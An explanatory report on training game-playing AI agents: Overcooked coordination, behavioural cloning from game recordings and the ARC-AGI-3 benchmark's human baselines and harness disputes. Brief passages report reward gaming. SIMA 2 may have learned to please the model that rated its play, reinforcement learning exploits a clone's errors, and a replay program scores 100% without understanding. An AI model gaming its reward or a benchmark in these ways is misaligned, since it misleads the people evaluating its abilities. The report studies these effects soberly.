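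Short games leave an agent little time to adapt to its partner's style. The user study in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) therefore used four-minute games of 2,400 steps, while earlier work often used 400 or 600.

### New kitchens and language-model partners

Carroll and colleagues wondered whether an agent trained in many different kitchens would learn more general habits and cooperate better with people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) supports this idea. An agent trained by self-play in a huge range of generated kitchens cooperated better with people than one trained with a varied population of partners.

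Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens used in training. Their agent trained with six self-play agents at several stages of training, in generated kitchens that excluded the five originals. It also learned to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires anticipating the partner's move. In tests with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it scored significantly higher than five other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play.

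The agent's internal state reflected its partner's skill, more clearly as a game went on. In Coordination Ring, when its AI partner was well trained, the agent tended to put its onion in the nearest pot, where the partner could be expected to add another. With a weaker AI partner, it tended to fill the other pot and complete at least one soup. For human partners, the skill estimate only loosely matched the experience they reported.

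Zhang and colleagues used Carroll and colleagues' recordings only to train clones for testing. None of the other agents in their user study had trained with a human clone, so the study does not show whether recordings would have improved their agent further. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) adds a case with two people and one agent in the same kitchen. A clone of one player does not cover this case, because the two people can coordinate with each other as well as with the agent.

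Language models can act as partners without any training on the game, but they often rely on ready-made routines. *DPMT* (2025) gives the model 21 of these, such as cooking a particular soup, while the human partner moves with the arrow keys. Slow replies are also a problem when the other cook keeps moving. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes two decision trees, one to predict the partner's behaviour and one to choose the agent's action. The tests measure decision time as well as score, and one of the six test partners is a behavioural clone. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) pairs language models with each other, so it does not show how well they would work with a person.

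### Prediction errors become errors in assistance

Training an agent with a clone ĥ means searching for the policy π that maximises the expected score J(π, ĥ). When the agent then plays with a real person h, the expected score is J(π, h). Because the clone is part of the training objective, an error in it can change which policy scores highest in training.

Suppose two cooks in Coordination Ring deliver ten soups if they walk in the same direction and four if they do not. Suppose also that the clone walks clockwise in 90% of games, but the agent's actual partner does so in 20%.

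| Agent's direction | Expected soups with the clone | Expected soups with this person |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Anticlockwise | 4.6 | 8.8 |

The agent learns to walk clockwise, which loses its partner an average of 3.6 soups per game. Its reward is correct and its training has succeeded, so the whole loss comes from the clone's prediction of the partner. More training with the same clone would not help and could do harm, because reinforcement learning tends to exploit a clone's errors, as Carroll and colleagues warn. If the clone always steps aside, for example, the agent learns to push through.

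A test with a second clone may not reveal the error, because both clones come from the same small pool of players. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the clone they used in training was probably closer to the second clone than to a real person.

All of these agents also receive the true score, whereas a real assistant would often have to work out what its partner wants. Alignment researchers call this problem an assistance game, in which the person and the agent share a goal that only the person knows. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Self-play therefore produces only agents that make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it.

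Adding more self-play partners would not prevent this, because they would all pursue the same score. The proposed remedy is to include partners with other preferences, even ones that lower the score. A recording of the tomato cook could suggest one such preference. As with the red and blue doors, though, it would show only the detour to the tomatoes, not whether the player dislikes onions or has misjudged the distance.

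## Agents trained on recordings of many games

VPT, AlphaStar, the Overcooked agents and Pearce and Zhu's 2022 agent for the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* each learned a single game. Pearce and Zhu could not generate enough play for most reinforcement learning methods, so they collected 95 hours of human play from public servers, about 5.5 million frames, and trained a behavioural clone on it. They supplemented these recordings with smaller sets of expert play. Another game would have required new recordings, a new network and a new list of actions.

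A model that learns many games at once needs a set of actions that fits them all. If a player can press up to four of 96 keys together, there are about 3.5 million combinations before counting mouse movements. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) describes Open-P2P, which avoids this problem by predicting the keys one after another, then the mouse. Goals also vary more across many games, so most of the new datasets pair recorded play with written instructions.

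### Four sources of recordings

Experienced players recorded more than 8,300 hours of popular 3D games for Open-P2P, including their key presses and mouse movements. A commercial vision-language model, which accepts images and text, then generated an instruction that could have led to each stretch of play. Yue and colleagues also recorded corrections, in which a person took over when the agent got stuck and then handed back the controls. These corrections serve the same purpose as DAgger's labels but make up less than 1% of the data. The trained networks have 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters and can play in real time on a high-end consumer graphics card.

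In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used seven licensed commercial games and three research environments. Some participants played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, where one person gave instructions and the other played. These instructions came before the actions, whereas a description written afterwards may give the player a purpose they did not have. The team trained a version of Google's language model Gemini on the recordings to write key presses and mouse movements as text.

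In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of public videos from 818 creators that show the player's controller in a corner of the screen. They trained a network to read button presses and joystick positions from the image of the controller. In a test against logged inputs, the network identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames and explained 84% of the variance in joystick positions.

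A model trained on all this video predicted "no action" too often, so Magne and colleagues kept only stretches in which the player was active at least half the time. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games, but over 15,000 of those hours come from 15 games. The NitroGen model has 500 million parameters and predicts the next 16 actions from one frame.

*AceAction-5M* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset but no model, and gives the dataset's size as about 5,180 hours in one place and 5,028 in another. Company staff recorded about 2,150 hours, and another 2,100 hours are *Counter-Strike* matches collected online. The rest comes from Open-P2P and VPT. The dataset covers 42 games, but *Peacekeeper Elite* and two *Counter-Strike* games account for 77% of the hours.

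The main addition is a set of labels that divide each recording wherever the player's objective changes, for example from scouting an entrance to fighting an enemy. Vision-language models wrote and checked the labels. Human reviewers then inspected 500 play-throughs, with a pass rate of 95.8%. The "5M" refers to 5.5 million labelled episodes. Many overlap because the method cuts several clips of different lengths that end at the same place. Zhang and colleagues did not train an agent on the dataset, so its value for learning new games remains untested.

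### Games absent from training

SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor in the games it had trained on, and performed almost as well as experienced human players. The recordings were essential to this result, since the same Gemini model without game training completed only 3.2% of tasks.

The SIMA Team then tested SIMA 2 on *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, and on 50 kinds of Minecraft task. Neither game was in the recordings. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points in each game, and completed 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task. People who had never played these games succeeded in 32% of a sample of *ASKA* tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team counted only these players' first attempts, because people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks.

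The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player, but warns against a direct comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent explored poorly. Minecraft was also only partly new to the agent, because Gemini had general knowledge of the game from earlier training.

Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on all but one game, then trained it further on recordings of that game. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch on the same recordings. With 30 hours of recordings from a 3D action role-playing game, the earlier training raised the success rate by 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and 5% in tasks specific to the game. These gains are relative, so 52% could mean a rise from 40% to 61%. The result shows that the earlier training makes a new game easier to learn, but not how well NitroGen plays a game it has never seen.

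Yue and colleagues mainly compared their four model sizes with one another. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test of both open models on five 3D games from OmniGameArena, a recent benchmark with scores of up to 1. NitroGen averaged 0.064 and Open-P2P 0.037. In the three games for which the paper lists a random-play score, that score averaged 0.032, compared with 0.060 for NitroGen and 0.029 for Open-P2P. NitroGen was at a disadvantage because it cannot follow written instructions. Even so, training on thousands of hours of varied human play did not produce a model that could play whatever game it was given.

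### Causal confusion

A clone can predict a player's actions very well by relying on the wrong cue. Yue and colleagues take their example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). A network learns to drive from recordings in which the car's brake light is visible. The light is on in almost every frame where the driver is braking, so the network may learn to brake when it sees the light. If it does, the car will not brake for an obstacle that appears while the light is off.

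Past actions can mislead a clone in the same way. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and the driver brakes for ten of them in the middle. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action predicts 98% of the actions correctly, because it is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops. But if it drives by itself and starts without braking, it will never brake.

Game players also hold keys for many frames, and an earlier model from the same company, Player2, ran into this problem. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *Pixels to Play* that their model did well on recordings but played poorly until they hid its past actions. Hiding them also removed useful information. In *Need for Speed*, players can shift into gear at any time during the countdown to a race, and they become more likely to do so as it goes on. A model without its past actions has no record of whether it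 has already shifted, so it cannot learn this pattern.

Open-P2P receives its own past actions as input because this made its play more human-like. For example, it holds an action for several frames before switching. Causal confusion was severe when Yue and colleagues used little data and had the main network predict every key directly. It became much weaker when they used more data and a separate small network that turned the main network's output into key presses.

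To study the effect of network depth, they built a small version of the braking problem. The network receives one signal for an obstacle, one for the brake light and three random numbers. Its score is

log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is ln 9, or about 2.2. A network that follows the light has a negative score. Deeper networks learned the correct rule faster. A network with no hidden layers could have represented the rule, but training made no progress towards it.

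Yue and colleagues tested the full-size models by replacing about half the frames in a sequence with frames from other scenes in the same game, while leaving the past actions unchanged. They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change, which would be small for a model that copies its last action. The divergence grew with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset.

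This test shows that the images affect the model's actions, but not that it responds to the right part of them. A *Doom* clone that fires at the flash of its own weapon would also react to the change. Tests of actual play are therefore important, and they favour the larger models less clearly. In a hovercraft race, the largest model took 36.8 seconds per lap and the smallest 41.1, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 8.8 over 16 runs. Human raters who did not know which model was playing also preferred the larger ones.

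More data had diminishing returns. For the largest model, the prediction loss on unseen recordings followed

L(D) = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.2336,

where D is the number of training frames. Doubling the data removes about 15% of the loss above the floor of 1.111, and halving that part would take about 19 times as much data.

NitroGen cannot copy past actions because it never receives them. But Magne and colleagues had to hide the on-screen controller during training so that the model could not read the player's input from it.

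Yue and colleagues also traced some of the gap between prediction and play to image processing. The training videos were compressed, while the live game was not, and a different program shrank the images in each case, with slightly different results. People could not see the difference, but it changed the model's output. Using the same resizing program for both and adding random visual changes during training reduced the problem.

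### Added reasoning and practice

After behavioural cloning, SIMA 2 practised in its training games on tasks that a program could check. The SIMA Team then let it learn *ASKA* without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another rated videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 trained on its rated play and repeated the cycle.

The original agent reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average rating exceeded that of experienced human players. The same kind of model provided both the training reward and the final ratings, so the agent may partly have learned to do what the model rates highly, as in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with frozen reward models. A separate test with a person giving instructions is more convincing. The improved agent got much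 further through the game's sequence of tools and buildings than the original, and built a shelter within an hour.

Recordings do not contain the players' thoughts, so Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, had a Gemini model write a goal for each play-through and a reason for each action in 16.4 hours of play selected from 172 games. The reasons are only plausible guesses, which the model made after seeing the recorded action and the frames up to that point, but no later frames.

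Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to produce these reasons and actions. The models then practised in 16 synthetic games that involved aiming, fighting, driving, navigation or menus, and a program awarded the points. The table shows how often the smaller 9-billion-parameter model succeeded across 300 Minecraft tasks.

| Stage of training | Combat | Harvesting | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
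| Before game training | 11.8% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| After cloning with added reasons | 12.5% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| After practice in synthetic games | 52.3% | 10.4% | 38.3% |

Nearly all the improvement was in combat, which five of the synthetic games trained directly. Minecraft was absent from the practice stage, but the cloning data included VPT recordings of it. In the same test, Open-P2P succeeded in seven of 2,400 attempts and NitroGen in none.

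Cloning added little by itself for this model, but it made practice far more effective. On a smaller set of 100 tasks, the model's success rate was 51.7% with cloning before practice and 16.7% without it. More varied practice also raised the success rate, from 39.3% with two kinds of synthetic game to 51.7% with all 16, for the same total number of practice games.

### Scripted teachers in place of people

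Liu and colleagues replace all human play with play by scripted teachers. They give an AI coding agent a description of a skill, such as hitting moving targets. The agent writes a game, a program that checks whether the player has followed the instruction, and a scripted teacher. The teacher can read the exact position of every target and obstacle, but it plays through ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs. A student model, which receives only the screen and the instruction, learns by behavioural cloning from the teacher's successful games.

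Each game has paired tasks in the same scene, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. Liu and colleagues discard any game whose checking program accepts the wrong colour, so that the student doesn't learn tasks in which the instruction makes no difference.

The resulting model, Script2Play, was trained on 150 hours of scripted play in Minecraft and 41 Roblox games. It averaged 0.640 on the five OmniGameArena games, compared with 0.361 for the best model trained on human play, which used 1,600 hours. These models also differ in size and design, so Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two copies of the same model on 8.7 hours of Minecraft play each, one on human recordings and the other on scripted play of the same tasks. On 136 new tasks, the scripted copy's success rate was 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points higher throughout training. A third copy,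 trained on 40.4 hours of human play, did better than the scripted copy on menus, but worse overall once the scripted copy had been through its data twice.

One likely reason is that scripted play contains little wandering and matches its instructions exactly. The usefulness of scripted play depends on the skills the teachers cover. Versions of Script2Play trained without combat games scored zero in OmniGameArena's shooting game. General models can also do well without this training. On a Minecraft benchmark, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 74.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 82.7%, compared with 69.6% for Script2Play. Scripted teachers can replace people as a source of training data, but their play doesn't provide a human baseline or evidence about what people want.

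### Teaching a clone a preference

A clone reproduces the whole range of behaviour in its recordings, including behaviour its designers do not want. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, tested whether the methods used to make language models more helpful could narrow that range. They used *Bleeding Edge*, an online game for two teams of four. At the start of a match, each player runs to one of three jump pads, which launch them towards different parts of the map. The researchers wanted the agent always to choose the same pad:

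1. They trained a clone on 9,875 hours of human play. It reached a jump pad in 56% of 1,000 attempts.
2. They trained it further on 300 successful play-throughs, 100 for each pad. It now reached a pad in 89% of attempts and used all three.
3. A program compared pairs of the agent's attempts. It preferred the chosen pad to the others, any pad to none, and faster attempts to slower ones.
4. A reward model learned from these comparisons through the same formula as T-REX. It used the clone's own network to interpret the images, and needed only about 100 comparisons to predict over 90% of new ones correctly.
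5. The agent practised for about a day, with the reward model scoring each attempt.

The agent learned to choose the left pad consistently, but when the target was the right pad, it succeeded in only about 40% of attempts. After step 2, hardly any of its successful runs to the right pad began from the starting points on the right, so from those points it almost never did anything the reward model could reinforce. Before step 5, Jelley and colleagues therefore cloned the 20% of attempts with the highest predicted reward. The agent then learned to reach either pad in nearly every attempt.

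A simpler reward model, which did not use the clone's network, learned the wrong goal. Its accuracy for the right pad fell to about 20% as it received more comparisons. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned to reward short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right pad began. Every comparison was correct, but the model could fit most of them without using the pad, a problem much like causal confusion in a clone.

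The experiment shows that preferences can select one behaviour from a mixed set of recordings. It is an easy case because a program supplied the preferences, so they were always consistent. A game designer who wants an agent to play "defensively" would be less consistent, and checking the result would be harder than counting jump pads.

### Consent, licences and privacy

Recording a commercial game usually involves both the studio that owns it and the player whose behaviour is recorded. The SIMA Team obtained licences for its games and informed consent from its participants, and paid them for their time. The *Bleeding Edge* recordings came from ordinary matches, and players had accepted data collection in the licence agreement when they first logged in. This is a weaker form of consent than agreeing to take part in a particular study. The researchers had a data-sharing agreement with the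 studio and approval from an ethics board, and they removed the players' Xbox IDs.

The staff who recorded play for AceAction-5M consented, and Zhang and colleagues anonymised the recordings. They do not report consent from the players in the *Counter-Strike* matches collected online. Magne and colleagues also do not report asking NitroGen's 818 video creators for permission. Some of the videos show live chat, which can include messages from viewers.

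Published recordings are hard to withdraw because other researchers copy them into new collections. For example, AceAction-5M and the training data for Player-1 both include material from Open-P2P. There is also commercial demand for such recordings. *Pixels to Play* lists AI teammates, game characters and automated testers as possible products, and Player2 is exploring ways to record its users with their consent.

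## ARC-AGI-3 and a human baseline for unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, released it in March 2026 to measure how efficiently an AI agent learns an unfamiliar game. The human baseline comes from members of the public on their first attempt, whereas the Atari tester had practised each game for two hours.

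### Games without instructions

In the games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. The controls are up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any square. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions give no advantage. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine several things the player has learned.

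Players get no instructions on how to win, and the designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. To keep the games varied, the designers compared the length of a single program that could solve two games with the combined length of two separate solutions. They considered the games too similar if the single program was at most half as long.

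Random play should complete a level at most once in 10,000 tries, with exceptions for the introductory levels. In the game *ls20*, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones and share few of their mechanics.

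### Testing members of the public

The foundation ran test sessions three times a week at a centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants earned $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. They could restart a level but not return to an earlier one.

According to ARC Prize's April 2026 post *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI models received the same information: a short prompt and the list of available actions. The models' prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nobody mentioned AI testing to the human participants.

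A game entered the benchmark only if at least two of the about ten people who tried it finished it. If fewer did, the developers watched the recordings to see where players got stuck, then revised the game or dropped it.

The paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games and played for 428 hours in total. The post, published six days before the paper's date, reports 458 participants. Neither explains the difference. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through many games with little effort, so perhaps only one count includes these people. The paper also says exactly ten people tested each game, but the public games each had between 10 and 54 plays.

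### From action counts to a score

RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency) compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed. Reasoning and tool use do not count as actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

A level that the agent does not complete scores 0. For a completed level, the foundation divides the baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The squaring is meant to give little credit for trying things blindly until something works. The foundation also stops a commercial model after five times the baseline number of actions, so any level the model completes scores at least 4%.

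Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score for a game with n levels is the weighted average

E = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

An agent that completes only the first k of a game's n levels can score at most (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n) on that game, however efficient it was. The final result is the average score over all games.

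The table works through an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 3 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.84. Dividing this by 15, the sum of the weights, gives a score of 38.9%. An agent that completes four of five levels can score at most 66.7%. If this agent had also completed level 5 in 50 actions, it would have scored 72%.

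The equation in the paper puts the cap inside the square, as min(1.15, h / a)², which would allow a level score of up to 1.32. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both limit a level score to 1.15 (115%). In the example, the printed equation would raise the game score to 40.1%.

### Why the baseline moved to the median player

At first, the second-best human player on each level set the baseline, and no level's score could exceed 100%. ARC Prize announced changes to both rules in April, after nearly a million submissions on the public games.

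One reason was that a lucky player could set a baseline that equally good but less lucky players could not match. On at least one level, a player cannot tell at the start which route is shortest, and an early wrong choice rules out the lowest possible action count. The baseline is now the *upper median*, which is the middle action count among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. Third place therefore sets the baseline for four players as well as for five.

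The change can make a large difference on a single level. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the upper-median player needed 30, an agent that needs 40 would score 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. ARC Prize put the overall effect of its two changes at half a percentage point, but the leading commercial models were completing very few levels at the time. The baseline stayed the same on the hardest levels, because when only two or three people complete a level, the second-best player is also the upper median.

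ARC Prize raised the cap to 115% because a strong player with one weak level could not reach 100%. Suppose a player earns the maximum on four levels of a five-level game, but scores only 64% on level 3 after using 25% more actions than the baseline. Under the old cap, the total is 92.8%. Under the new one, the weighted average is 104.8%, so the player receives 100%, the limit for the whole game.

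ARC Prize's statement that an AI scoring 100% has matched or beaten the median player on every level is no longer strictly true. As the example shows, an agent can make up for a weak result on one level by doing better on others.

### Do people solve 100% of the games?

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans". It also released 342 recordings of people playing the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). The table shows some of the easiest and hardest games.

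| Public game | Levels | Plays | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r11l* | 6 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| *tu93* | 9 | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| *tr87* | 6 | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| *lp85* | 8 | 54 | 15 (28%) |
| *g50t* | 7 | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| *sp80* | 6 | 12 | 2 (17%) |
| *bp35* | 9 | 14 | 2 (14%) |

In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished, and the hidden games are harder.

ARC Prize defends the 100% figure as a claim about games rather than individual players. At least two people finished each game, and typically five or more did, out of a small panel of ordinary people with no training. In the public set, 16 of the 25 games had five or more finishers. This is good evidence that the games require no special knowledge. But the 100% figure was certain in advance, because ARC Prize revised or removed every game that fewer than two people finished.

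The inclusion rule can also admit very hard games. If each of ten players has a 20% chance of finishing a game, at least two will finish it 62% of the time. At 10%, the game still passes 26% of the time, and a game that fails can be revised and tested again.

The 42% figure may understate what people can do. In *bp35*, four players completed eight of the nine levels. Across the whole study, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, far below the time limit, so many people seem to have given up early. Most of their pay was fixed, and the $5 bonus gave them a reason to leave a hard game for an easier one. But the foundation excluded low-effort sessions and counted an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions. If the released recordings follow the same rules, they omit people who gave up almost immediately.

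The launch paper contrasts the human figure of 100% with AI scores below 1%, but the two are measured differently. Humans are credited with solving a game if any two people finish it, in any number of actions, while an AI score describes a single system and penalises extra actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but anyone can check the estimate against the released recordings. The models of March 2026 still scored far below 48%.

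Each level's baseline also leaves out players who got stuck, because it includes only the people who completed that level. Two people completed the last level of *bp35*, which carries a fifth of the game's score, and the slower of them sets the baseline. The last level of *sp80* carries 29% of that game's score, and its baseline also depends on two people. People who get this far are probably better than the average player, so an agent that scores 100% has matched the typical finisher, a higher standard than the typical participant. With only two finishers, though, one distracted player can make a level's baseline far too easy.

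In 2025, Kevin Wei and co-authors published a checklist for reporting human baselines in AI evaluations, which covers how researchers choose participants, run the tests, and analyse and document the results. The ARC-AGI-3 study is strong on how it ran the tests. The foundation reports the pay, time limits and rules for an attempt, gave people and models the same information, and released step-by-step recordings for the public games. Its choice of participants is weaker, because they all came to one centre in San Francisco and the foundation did not control for demographics. The paper also does not report how many low-effort sessions it excluded or the margin of error for the baselines.

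### Scores from March to December 2026

When the benchmark came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among commercial models, with 0.5% on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two harnesses that handle the model's memory differently. The Standard harness is the same for every company. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed.

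A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The last three rows of the table show the results that the foundation released on 4 December, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
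| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The 96% figure probably comes from the run with the Provider Adapter, because a model that beat the median on 96% of all levels would score far above 62.7%.

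Astra therefore needed less interaction with a new game than the typical person who completed the same level. But the comparison is not quite even, because people had limited time and earned their bonus for finishing, so trying a key often made more sense than stopping to think. Some restarted levels to find a shorter solution, though their bonus didn't depend on using fewer actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. RHAE also doesn't account for monetary cost, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game.

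### OpenAI's objection to the harness

OpenAI had criticised the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model kept a record of its moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including the record of the model's early moves.

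OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that the fairest settings are those customers use.

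The foundation had explained in *ARC-AGI-3* why it wanted a minimal interface. A harness can contain a lot of human problem-solving, such as strategies for this type of game, but the benchmark is meant to measure the model's intelligence, not the engineer's. People come to the testing centre without special preparation, so the models should have none either. A single interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

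A harness from Duke University lets the model search its own history by writing code. Researchers developed it on three public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of *tr87*, but the model scored 0% in *bp35* with or without it. Neither game was among the original three, so the gains carry over to some new games but not others. The foundation, however, cites the harness as evidence that such gains do not carry over to unseen games.

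OpenAI's two settings are also a different case because the company did not design them for ARC-AGI-3. According to the website Noqta, Chollet now makes a similar distinction, rejecting harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepting general settings open to every customer. ARC Prize reports the two kinds of result separately because, in its view, they measure different things.

The Provider Adapter is the more natural choice for comparing models with people, because human players remember the reasoning behind their last move. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, and it also shows how well a model can decide what to write down for later. It might still favour some models, since they have trained with different kinds of memory.

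The results for different amounts of reasoning show how much memory matters. ARC Prize lists these scores and costs (to the nearest $100) for GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
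| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. It also lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer actions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. One explanation is that, under the Standard harness, the model uses much of its reasoning to recover what it had already worked out.

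Constantin rightly warns that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. But the article's title overstates the point. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. With OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Reaching 99.9% took both a better model and a better memory.

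### Why a recording can score 100%

The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on every public game without using any AI, by replaying the actions from human play. This works because the games are deterministic. RHAE counts actions and doesn't measure whether the player understood them, so an efficient human solution earns full marks each time it is replayed. The foundation also uses replays of known wins and losses to test its own software.

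Atari researchers counter this kind of memorisation with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. These repeats would also disrupt a stored solution in ARC-AGI-3, but they would add noise to the action counts used in scoring. The foundation relies on secrecy instead. Its official leaderboard never includes public-set scores, and it has released recordings only for the public games.

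Even without a replay program, a model may benefit from published solutions because it may have seen them in training. The foundation suspects this happened with the earlier benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which gives puzzles as grids of numbers that stand for colours. When tested, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt did not mention colours. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, which may help even if no test puzzle has leaked. This is why the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games differ so much from the public ones.

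Contamination of the public games is a bigger problem for comparing the model's 38.3% with the average tester's 48% than for OpenAI's comparison of two harnesses. The testers had certainly never seen the games, but the model may have. Both harness runs used the same model, so any solutions it had memorised were available in both.

Outside researchers can check the human baselines for the 25 public games, but the official scores come from hidden games whose recordings they cannot see. The paper gives only totals for the whole study, though the foundation could publish the number of players, finishers and baseline actions for each hidden game without revealing much about the solutions.

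Every test sends the semi-private games to the servers of the company that runs the model, and the foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks. Astra scored 37 points lower in one harness than in the other, which is some evidence against memorised solutions, since a memorised list of actions should work equally well in both.

The foundation's competition, where entries run offline on the fully private games, provides better evidence that AI systems can learn unseen games. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal. The same team had won a small preview competition in 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned which actions would change the picture.

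Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open language model for nine hours on a single graphics card. The agent tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out, so it could consult them after earlier parts of the game had dropped out of the model's memory. Frieder's team built the system specifically for such puzzles, so its score reflects their engineering as well as the model.

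## How people and models play the same games

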